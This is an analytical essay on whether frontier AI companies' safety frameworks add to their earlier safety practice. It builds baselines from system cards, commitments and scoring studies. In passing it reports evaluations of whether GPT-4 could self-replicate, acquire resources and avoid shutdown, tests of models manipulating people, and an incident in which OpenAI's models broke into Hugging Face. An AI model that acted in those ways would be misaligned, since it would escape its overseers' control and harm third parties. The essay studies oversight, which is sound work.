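# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks go beyond developers' existing practice

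## What it means for a framework to go beyond existing practice

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a company that builds some of the most capable AI models sets out how it will test them for severe risks and which safeguards it will apply. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three deal mainly with catastrophes, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help or an AI system that its developer can no longer control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, but admit that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

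Each company wrote its own framework, and no law required the first companies to do so. A company in that position can publish what it already does as a commitment, or it can commit to something burdensome that it would otherwise have put off. Even a close reading will not always show an outsider which of the two a company has done.

### Where frameworks came from and what they contain

The idea came from ARC Evals, a nonprofit, now called METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2023 it published an outline of what it called responsible scaling policies and disclosed that it had helped Anthropic write the policy released a few days earlier, according to *Scaling AI Safely*, an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research group. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection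 AI published statements on the same theme. Alaga and colleagues did not count those statements as frameworks and found only four frameworks in 2024, the fourth from Magic, a smaller developer.

The number of published frameworks grew after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, promising to publish a framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, from the same twelve developers as in its March 2025 edition. According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, still had none. METR also left out IBM, which had summarised its existing AI governance practices. On that description, IBM's document records what the company already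 did and adds no new commitments.

Most frameworks share the same parts, including capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026 OpenAI placed a model at that level for the first time, as it announced in *Path to Astra*.

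Developers use tests, called evaluations, to check whether a model has reached a threshold. In seven of the twelve frameworks, they commit to drawing out the model's full ability, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The safeguards fall into two groups. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters. Deployment safeguards, such as filters and restricted access, limit what users can get out of the model. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks and weight security in eleven.

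A decision rule connects test results to action. Under its first framework, OpenAI scored each model on a scale from low to critical after taking its safeguards into account. It could release only models that scored medium or below and continue developing only those that scored high or below. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training larger models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet the required safety procedures. In December 2025, METR counted nine frameworks that set conditions for halting a release and eight that set conditions for halting development.

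Five large developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published fuller frameworks by July 2026, as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still judged in its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

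### Three questions that readers often merge

Weak enforcement provisions are a flaw in a framework, but they do not determine whether it went beyond what the company was already doing. "Beyond existing practice" can also mean several things.

In the narrowest sense, existing practice means *current practice*, the safeguards and tests the developer was using on the day it adopted the framework. Readers can often check whether a clause goes beyond current practice by comparing it with documents the company had already published.

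*Planned practice* covers the safeguards that the developer already intended to introduce, with or without a framework. A clause may require something new and still add nothing to a plan that the company had already approved and funded. Planned practice is harder to see because plans usually stay inside the company, but some are public. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that would match the combined results of the outside researchers it pays to look for them. It wrote that it had moderate confidence of success and a technical path in mind. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it finished in October 2026, nearly three months early. The published deadline may have sped up the work, but the work may equally have been well advanced when Anthropic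 set the deadline.

A framework's *effect* is the difference between what the developer did with the framework and what it would have done without one. Nobody can observe what it would have done without one, and even a dramatic event may have several possible causes. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its framework was one possible reason, because OpenAI could not rule out that its next model had reached the framework's Critical threshold. Another was that OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which might have led even a company with no framework to pause.

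People who praise frameworks tend to switch between different senses of going beyond existing practice. The Federation of American Scientists called the promises in the first two frameworks "costly signals" that the developers were serious. Whether they were costly depends on what Anthropic and OpenAI would have done anyway, which readers cannot tell from the wording of the promises.

Systematic grading of frameworks does not compare them with earlier practice either. Alaga and colleagues propose seven criteria, among them whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, how feasible its commitments are and how open it is to outside scrutiny, but none compares the framework with the developer's earlier conduct. The feasibility criterion even favours companies that have done similar things before. That is reasonable if the concern is whether companies can keep their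 promises, but a framework that only codified old habits would do well on it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise scores twelve frameworks on their content. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. The scores show that the frameworks fall well short of good risk management, but they don't measure how much the frameworks changed what the companies do.

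### Depth, and why good compliance proves little

Political scientists faced this problem earlier with treaties. In the early 1990s, a group of scholars observed that states mostly keep their international agreements, with little punishment for violations, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people had thought. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance might be high because the treaties were easy to keep. They proposed measuring a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

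They give the example of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts similarly few wrong notes in both districts and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that an orchestra short of practice can switch to easier music. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with, so a low count of violations is hard to interpret without some measure of how difficult they are.

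For any one safeguard, let *r* be the level a commitment requires, *a* the level the party actually reaches, and *b* the level it would have reached without the commitment.

- The party complies if *a* is at least *r*.
- The depth of the commitment is *r* − *b*, or zero if *b* is already as high as *r*.
- The effect of the commitment is *a* − *b*.

Compliance involves only *a* and *r*. A perfect record therefore carries no information about *b*, and both depth and effect depend on *b*.

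Downs and colleagues gave the example of the first American and Soviet agreement on strategic arms, which froze land-based missile launchers at about the number that the two sides already had or were building. They also cited Murdoch and Sandler, who concluded that the Montreal Protocol, which cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, codified reductions that polluters were prepared to make voluntarily. Most of the cuts came before ratification.

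The second half of the argument is about enforcement. In a simple model of two states that both start with tariffs of 100 percent, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as the agreed cut gets larger. A 5 percent cut holds if the penalty for cheating lasts two periods, but even a permanent penalty cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. If frameworks resemble treaties, a voluntary framework with no penalty for breaking it should usually be shallow, and a good record of compliance with it would be unsurprising.

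The comparison with treaties is imperfect because a framework is a single company's policy, and staff, customers or journalists may punish a broken promise in ways that the model leaves out. Downs and colleagues also conceded that their argument fails where the parties have little to gain by cheating, and a developer may want good safeguards for its own reasons. In one respect, though, their warning applies more strongly to a framework than to a treaty, because the same company chooses the commitments, carries them out and can change them. The index in METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023.

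When *b*, what the parties would have done without the agreement, can't be estimated directly, Downs and colleagues suggested using either the state of affairs when the parties signed or the trend in the years before, though they called both crude. Both also become outdated when circumstances change. Downs and colleagues gave the example of arms treaties around the end of the Cold War, where the baseline described a Soviet political system that no longer existed. A record of AI safeguards from 2023 has a similar weakness, since companies' models were far less capable then.

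### One developer, four clauses

Suppose a developer called Corvid adopts a framework in January. The table follows four of the framework's clauses over the next two years. Because Corvid is invented, the table can include a column for what would have happened without the framework.

| Clause | Practice in January | Without the framework | With the framework | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts test each model for two weeks before release | No outside tests, but a signed contract for tests from March | Two weeks | Two weeks | None |
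| Staff test each model for six weeks before release | Six weeks | Cut to two weeks when a rival launches | Six weeks | Four weeks of testing |
| Once a model reaches the cyberattack threshold, its weights stay on machines with no internet connection | No such machines and no plan for them | Nothing built | Corvid deletes the clause shortly before a model reaches the threshold | None |
| Corvid logs every employee's access to model weights | No log and no plan for one | No log | Log in place by summer | A working log |

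The clause on outside tests has no depth, because the contract for those tests already existed. The clause requiring six weeks of staff testing has a depth of four weeks. It required nothing new when Corvid adopted it, but it prevented Corvid from shortening the tests when a competitor's launch made that attractive. Comparing the text only with January's practice would get both clauses wrong, treating the outside tests as a step forward and the staff testing as codification. Neither stand-in for *b* would have revealed the depth of the staff testing clause, since practice in January was already six weeks and testing time had not been falling.

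Real developers could also cut back their safety practices under competitive pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. If those reports are right, OpenAI's framework did not prevent the change. A clause like Corvid's works only if it is specific enough for someone inside the company to cite and more awkward to delete than to obey.

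Of the four clauses, the rule on offline machines demanded the most, but it changed nothing because Corvid removed it before it applied. If Corvid had removed it after the threshold was reached, critics could at least have recorded a breach. The access log is the kind of case most people mean when they credit a framework with raising standards. Corvid had neither the safeguard nor a plan for it, and built it because the clause required it.

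### The order of the assessment

For a real developer, the third column starts empty, and most of the work is finding out what belongs there. The assessor would naturally start with the baseline, a dated record of what the company was doing and planning before it adopted its framework. The assessor then compares the first framework with that record, clause by clause, to separate what the company was already doing from what was new. Many clauses will be hard to classify because they apply only to models more capable than any that existed at the time. For these, the assessor has to judge separately how much they would require and how likely they are ever to apply.

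Once models reach the thresholds, the assessor can replace some of that judgement with evidence of what happened: which safeguards the company added, when it added them and whether they matched the text. The assessor then checks for Corvid's manoeuvre with the offline machines, a rule that the company loosened before it applied, and for practice that slipped while the text stayed the same. Laws that now require frameworks complicate the assessment from then on, because a company may be obeying a statute where it once kept a promise. The last and hardest step is to separate the framework's effect from other pressures towards stronger safeguards, including the developer's customers, competitors and own accidents.

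## Establishing what developers did before they had frameworks

The obvious end date for each company's baseline is the day it published its first framework. Anthropic published its first on 19 September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Companies draft a framework for months before they publish it, so it is hard to tell what they were already doing without it. In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), Anthropic wrote that it planned to make public commitments "in the near future" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Its framework followed six months later. Staff who know that such a policy is coming may start building what it will require, so a safeguard that first appeared in June 2023 could be an existing practice or an early result of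 the framework. Outsiders can rarely tell which. Counting it in the baseline will probably understate what the framework added, and leaving it out will probably overstate it. It is safer to record two dates for each company, the first public sign of drafting and the day of publication, and to flag every safeguard that first appears between them.

The best evidence of earlier practice is usually a system card, the report on risks and tests that a company publishes with a new model, because it ties a test to a named model and a date. The company still decides what goes into it. A research paper is good evidence that a method existed, but seldom that anyone used it before a release. A pledge shows what a company said it intended to do, and when it said so. Statements to governments cover more topics because the government sets the questions, but companies write them for an audience they want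 to reassure. For a decision that left no document, staff testimony may be the only evidence, and it is the kind most likely to be distorted by hindsight.

### OpenAI and GPT-4

The fullest record of safety work from before any framework is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and its attached system card. The model finished training in August 2022, and that month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. More than 50 experts contributed, from fields including biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before the launch. It had probably done similar work before, since *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) cites a 2022 document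 on the risks of DALL·E 2, the company's image generator.

The testers asked GPT-4 and ordinary search engines the same questions about weapons. They found that GPT-4 shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. They could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Its tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiring people through the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The early versions it tested were ineffective at this, but the released model could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which are relevant to the result. ARC Evals also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task) to draw out hidden ability. OpenAI conceded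 in the system card that a reliable judgement would need both the final version and fine-tuning by ARC. That admission is a baseline for judging later framework clauses that promise to test a model's full ability.

OpenAI also reported that it trained GPT-4 to refuse certain requests and added classifiers (smaller models that sort text into categories) to its monitoring for misuse. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5 did. That figure covers everything OpenAI's policies forbade, so it gives little indication of how well the safeguards protected against weapons misuse.

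Before launching GPT-4 in early 2023, OpenAI hired expert forecasters to predict how the launch might speed up the race between AI developers. They expected that waiting another six months would slow the race, but OpenAI did not delay the launch further. Although it may have had good reasons, the episode suggests that OpenAI collected a lot of advice about the release and remained free to set it aside.

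### Anthropic's biosecurity tests and the Claude it kept back

Anthropic published less about the same months. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, eight weeks before Anthropic's framework, describes a project on biological weapons. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who probed its model through a special interface without the monitoring used on the public version. The model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most areas, but there were signs that larger models were more capable of it. Readers cannot rank this effort against OpenAI's from the published numbers, because OpenAI reported how many experts it used while Anthropic reported hours.

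The project must have begun around January 2023, before the essay announcing the coming commitments. This is decent evidence that Anthropic would have tested for biological risk even without a framework, although much of the work took place after March.

The safeguards described in the same post are harder to verify. Anthropic wrote that changes to training had meaningfully reduced harmful output, that classifier-based filters made it harder to extract a chain of expert-level information, and that "these are now deployed" in its public model. It did not say when it had introduced them, and it published no measurement of how well they worked. The claim may well be true, but the announcement alone doesn't establish what Anthropic did in practice. To judge whether a framework's requirement for filters against biological misuse adds anything new, an assessor would need to know what the filters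 of July 2023 blocked.

According to the March 2023 essay, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it to the public. The company began to deploy Claude once the gap between the model and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a later statement from Anthropic to the British government, adds that the company had given some outside researchers access since 2022, before Claude was on sale.

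Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the story again on a podcast in 2026. According to NDTV, he said Anthropic had feared that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. The essay had emphasized research, though it also warned against safety work that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology. The two accounts are compatible, but I would give the essay more weight because it was written within a year of the decision. By the time of the podcast, Anthropic's restraint had become part of its public reputation.

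The earlier account therefore deserves more weight.

People disagree about whether the restraint achieved anything. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one reader gave Anthropic some credit for it. Another guessed, with about 30 percent confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This disagreement hardly matters for a baseline. Anthropic held a model back before any policy told it to, so a later delay would not necessarily be due to its framework. But this was a single decision, which Amodei called a "one-time overhang", and Anthropic ended the delay because competitors had caught up.

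### What Google DeepMind's paper records

The main document for Google DeepMind is a research paper from May 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities such as cyberattack, deception and help with acquiring weapons. If the results were worrying, developers should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. The paper also proposed that they assess the risks before each release and write internal policies for responding to what they find. It included most of the parts of a safety framework a year before Google DeepMind had one.

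Nearly all of this is recommendation rather than a description of how the company worked. Shevlane and colleagues did report that Google DeepMind had "ongoing projects" to test language models for manipulation. One was a game called Make-me-say, in which the model has to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a particular word. They also wrote that very few existing evaluations deliberately targeted risks on an extreme scale. Google DeepMind was therefore building tests in May 2023, but the paper gives no evidence that a result had ever affected a release.

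"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., 2023) states that ARC Evals tested both Claude and GPT-4 for self-replication before their wider release. Its co-authors included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which then housed ARC Evals, so people from both the developer and the evaluator stood behind the statement about Claude. Two OpenAI employees were also co-authors, and the lead author worked at Google DeepMind. Staff at all three companies were thus discussing the idea of linking tests to decisions by spring 2023, which makes it harder to guess what each company would have done without a framework.

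### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about risks and to report what their models could and could not do. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether outside experts would get to test the final version. OpenAI had left the same questions open with GPT-4 four months earlier.

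Several commentators thought the companies had promised little that was new. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged that they might already be following most of the guidelines, with watermarks for AI-generated content as the exception. It noted that many established companies already employed outsiders to test for safety and security. Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, asked whether the promises were likely to change much about how the companies operated, in a column whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House's A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*

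Others expected little because nobody would enforce the promises. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher, told Tech Brew (2023) that they did not expect much to come of them. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called the agreement "toothless" in Tampa Free Press' *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Vows From Big Tech; Experts Are Unimpressed* and predicted that things would continue much as normal. This complaint about enforcement would apply even if the companies had promised a great deal. The separate charge that they were already doing what they promised is about how much the promises would change, and supporting it requires a dated record of what the companies did before.

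The record supports the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic were already red teaming their models before the July commitments. Both had brought in outside experts months earlier, and Anthropic wrote that it had advocated for the commitments. There is much less evidence about how developers protected model weights.

### What the Wang study can and cannot add

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to check whether companies kept these commitments. It covers all sixteen companies that had signed by then, eight of them in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks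 and press reports. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none scored full marks. Wang and colleagues report the average for this area as 17 percent in their abstract and 22.9 percent in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because with eleven zeros and only three companies meeting two of the three indicators, the average cannot exceed 17 percent.

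The scores measure disclosure, which is only loosely related to practice, so those zeros don't show that safeguards were missing. A company scored zero whenever the search found no sufficient public document. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

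The scores also do not describe the period before the frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks by the end of 2024, and the researchers consulted them along with other documents. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when either company tested its models in early 2023. Wang and colleagues released the evidence behind every score, so a patient assessor could exclude whatever postdates a company's framework and see what remains.

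Wang and colleagues found that the seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69 percent on average, while the eight that signed in September scored 45 percent. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so the researchers doubted that the extra time explained the gap. They suspected that the first group's business practices were a better fit for the commitments. If they are right, signing changed less for the first group than for the second. They do not claim to have measured change, and they recommend that companies report on their own progress, partly so that outsiders can tell whether a commitment altered what a company did.

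### The policies for the UK summit

The closest thing to a common record of developers' policies dates from 27 October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK Government, 2023) records that the government had asked leading companies to set out their policies in nine areas. Seven did so, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023). The minister said that publication "formalises their own position on AI safety", which comes close to describing it as codification.

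On the same day, the government published 42 practices it thought such companies should follow. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of fifteen researchers led from Cambridge, compared the two in a rapid review. They left out Inflection and scored six companies, giving each company two points for a practice it met, one for a possible match and none for one it did not meet.

| Company | Score | Rules tying safeguards to growing capability, October 2023 |
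|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Published in September |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | In preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | In preparation |
| Amazon | 58% | Not published |
| Meta | 48% | Not published |

These marks are for written policies, and the reviewers had no way to check whether developers followed them. Omissions from the policies can also be misleading. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, where the reviewers thought it had misread a question about training data in general as one about users' data. Its low mark there is therefore almost no evidence of how it handled training data.

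The larger problem is timing. Anthropic's answer on capability, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, restates the framework the company had adopted five weeks earlier, including the promise to pause. Using it as a baseline would compare the framework with itself, making it look as if the framework only wrote down existing practice. Anthropic's other answers are usable where they give a date for a practice, such as researchers' access to Claude since 2022. In *Red teaming and model evaluations*, the company also wrote that reliable evaluations were difficult to build, which matters when a clause depends on them.

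OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's October policies do predate their frameworks, but both companies were drafting the frameworks by then. OpenAI had announced a team to write a Risk-Informed Development Policy, though the reviewers could not tell whether the policy would set risk thresholds in advance or prepare for a pause. A safeguard that appears in both a company's October document and its later framework may therefore have come from the same draft.

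The review found that none of the six companies met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse by being ready to roll back or withdraw a model quickly. A framework clause requiring this might therefore go beyond existing practice, unless internal documents later show that companies had already made such preparations.

### The baseline as far as it goes

The table covers the practices of three developers up to the end of October 2023. *Documented* means the company published dates, numbers or methods, or an outside participant confirmed the practice. *Claimed* means the company asserted the practice without such evidence. *Unknown* means the sources don't show whether the company had the safeguard, and it may well have had it.

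Anthropic's column ends in September, when it published its framework. The table ends more than six months before Google DeepMind published its framework, so an assessor would need to add the papers that accompanied the first Gemini models during that time.

| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests before release | Documented: more than 50 experts on GPT-4, from August 2022 | Documented: ARC Evals tested Claude | Unknown |
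| Tests for biological weapons risk | Documented: GPT-4 compared with search engines | Documented: over 150 hours with experts, detailed results withheld | Unknown |
| Tests for self-replication or manipulation | Documented: early versions only, no fine-tuning | Documented: ARC Evals, conditions unclear | Claimed: manipulation tests in progress in May 2023 |
| Refusal training and misuse filters | Documented: 82% fewer responses to disallowed requests than GPT-3.5 | Claimed: in use by July 2023, effect unmeasured in public | Claimed: policy for the UK summit |
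| Protection of model weights | Claimed: policy for the UK summit | Unknown: pledged in July 2023 | Claimed: policy for the UK summit |
| Holding back a model on safety grounds | Claimed: six months of safety work before GPT-4's launch | Claimed: first Claude kept from the public in 2022 | Unknown |
| Rule linking test results to training or release | Unknown: policy in preparation | Unknown: commitments announced in March 2023 | Unknown: policy in preparation |

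## Comparing the first frameworks with earlier practice, clause by clause

The comparison starts with a list of everything the framework required the company to do on the day it took effect. Much of a framework's text describes risks, gives reasons or concerns models that nobody had built yet. The assessor sets that text aside and keeps the duties that applied to the company's existing models.

Each duty then goes into one of four classes. The company *already practised* it if an earlier document, or the framework itself, describes the company doing it. The company *already planned* it if it promised the duty in an earlier document for a reason other than the framework. A duty is *new* if it concerns something that did not exist before the framework, such as a post for overseeing the framework, or if earlier documents show the company doing less. Everything else, including any safeguard about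 which the company published nothing, is *impossible to tell*.

Some clauses need to be split before they can be compared with earlier practice. For example, a company that promises to test every model four times a year may have run the test before, but never that often. An assessor who treats that promise as one duty would be partly wrong to call it either old or new.

### Anthropic's first policy

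Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Each higher level required stricter safeguards. ASL-1 covered systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and required no safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic had in September 2023, including Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models at the next level of danger. Anthropic put off defining ASL-4.

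Anthropic acknowledged that ASL-2 would change little. In its announcement, it wrote that the ASL-2 measures "represent our current safety and security standards" and overlapped significantly with its White House commitments. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) similarly assures customers on its first page that the commitments do not alter Anthropic's present products "beyond safety practices we already engage in".

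The table checks that description one duty at a time. The first fourteen rows are ASL-2 safeguards, including six broad headings from an appendix on security. The last ten concern testing and how the policy is run. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own statements, because almost no independent record of its practice exists.

| Duty in force on 19 September 2023 | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|
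| Publish a model card (a report on abilities and limits) for each significant new model | Practised | Claude 2 had one |
| Maintain and enforce an acceptable use policy | Practised | Policy already published |
| Give users a way to report harmful output | Practised | Reporting tool and email address already existed |
| Train models to refuse harmful requests | Practised | Existing training method |
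| Scan prompts and answers with a classifier | Practised | Anthropic wrote that it "currently" did this |
| Limit access to model weights to staff who need it | Planned | White House pledge, July 2023 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Planned | White House pledge |
| Keep weights in a secure environment | Planned | White House pledge |
| Review suppliers' security | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
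| Control and log access to offices | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
| Train staff in security and respond quickly to incidents | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
| Isolate systems and restrict copies of weights | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
| Monitor infrastructure and obtain outside certification | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
| Hold compliance drills and outside security reviews | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
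| Test for signs of ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute | New | Earlier tests followed no published schedule |
| Repeat those tests every three months | New | Earlier tests followed no published schedule |
| Forecast a model's abilities before each training run | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
| Get board approval for changes to the policy | New | No policy existed to change |
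| Bind distribution partners to similar safety measures by contract | Impossible to tell | Partners already used the classifier, but their contracts are private |
| Document and test internal safety procedures | Impossible to tell | No dated record |
| Plan operations and finances for a pause in training | New | The rule on pausing dates from the policy |
| Publish test results where possible | Planned | White House pledge to report what models can do |
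| Report test results to the board and the company's trust | Impossible to tell | No record of what the board saw before |
| Have a Responsible Scaling Officer report each quarter on implementation | New | Post created for the policy |

The totals are as follows.

| | Practised | Planned | New | Impossible to tell | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 safeguards | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| Testing and running the policy | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
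| All duties | 5 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 24 |

None of the safeguards is clearly new. The duties that look new all concern how Anthropic would detect danger or who inside the company would be accountable for the policy.

If the announcement is accurate, all fourteen safeguards belong under "practised", and only four duties remain unknown. There is some reason to doubt it, because the policy lists "establishing" an insider threat programme among its commitments. This suggests that the programme, which Anthropic had promised the White House two months earlier, was unfinished. In the security appendix, however, Anthropic described its ASL-2 measures as "implemented" and promised to publish a fuller list of them once the research organisation RAND had released a report on securing model weights. A detailed list with dates would settle most of the six unknown rows.

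A pledge is also weaker evidence than a practice, and companies scored worst on protecting model weights in the study by Wang and colleagues. The three rows on weights could therefore understate how much changed. If Anthropic would otherwise have failed to keep its July pledge, repeating it in a policy with an officer and quarterly reports may have made a difference. Anthropic was drafting its policy when it made the pledge, but it made the pledge to a government alongside six other companies and would probably have done so without a policy.

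The count also depends on how the duties are divided. Merging the six security headings into one would leave 19 duties, and for five of those it would be impossible to tell whether they are new. The security headings also overlap with the three rows on weights, since both cover insiders and where copies are stored. The number of new duties stays at five under any of these choices, but it doesn't measure their size, since a duty to log visitors counts the same as a duty to keep enough money in reserve to stop training.

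### The new duties in Anthropic's text

According to the policy, Anthropic's earlier biological and autonomy tests had put a model similar to Claude 2 below ASL-3. As far as the record shows, Anthropic had not promised when it would test again.

The schedule relies on *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without improvements in training techniques. Anthropic promised tests after every fourfold rise, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to warn early, with a safety margin of about sixfold. If real danger begins at an effective compute of *D*, the warning should come at *D*/6. A model that just misses triggering the warning gets its next test at four times that level, or 2*D*/3, which is still below *D*. Without the margin, a model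 just below *D* could reach almost 4*D* before its next test.

This goes beyond the earlier record, which contains one six-month biology project and one set of autonomy tests. Anthropic might have kept testing on its own schedule as its models grew, so the depth of the clause (the gap between what it requires and what would have happened anyway) is uncertain. It is probably not zero, because testing in the middle of a training run takes time when a company most wants to finish.

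The promise to pause is harder to classify. It is missing from the table because it required no action in September 2023. Anthropic's announcement in March 2023 that it intended to make a commitment of this kind is not enough to classify the promise as "planned". Anthropic was then planning the framework itself, so the announcement does not show what it would have done without one. Under the promise, if a test gave a warning before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and staff would analyse the result. If they decided that the test had been too cautious, they could write a new one, revise the policy through its formal procedure and resume training.

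The table includes the duty to prepare for a pause. Anthropic wrote that it would manage its "plans and finances" so that it could afford to stop training or delay a model's release for a long time. Of the five duties, this is the most debatable one to call "new", since a careful company might keep reserves anyway. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reviewed five companies' frameworks and found that only Anthropic had ever mentioned planning for a pause, in a clause it later removed.

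Anthropic's board had to approve any change to the policy, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of the company's governing bodies. Anthropic also had to write the change into the public document before acting on it. Previously, its managers could alter a safety practice without telling anyone, so the clause removed some freedom. But there was an exception if a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, were close to causing a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (October 2023), Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management, called this a "white knight clause" that "kills commitments". That seems too strong for an exception that requires talks with governments and, where possible, a public justification. Still,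 it would let the board approve, in some circumstances, the opposite of what the policy requires.

The rule on reporting non-compliance was not in force when the policy was adopted. It is the last of eight procedural commitments that Anthropic lists under a sentence stating that they "apply at all ASLs", but Anthropic promised this one only "as part of reaching ASL-3". The rule calls for a system through which staff can report breaches, with an option to do so anonymously. In September 2023 the policy therefore guaranteed no reporting channel to an employee who saw a breach. The only report required was a quarterly one to the board and the trust on any deficiencies in carrying out the policy, and it came from the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also responsible for carrying the policy out.

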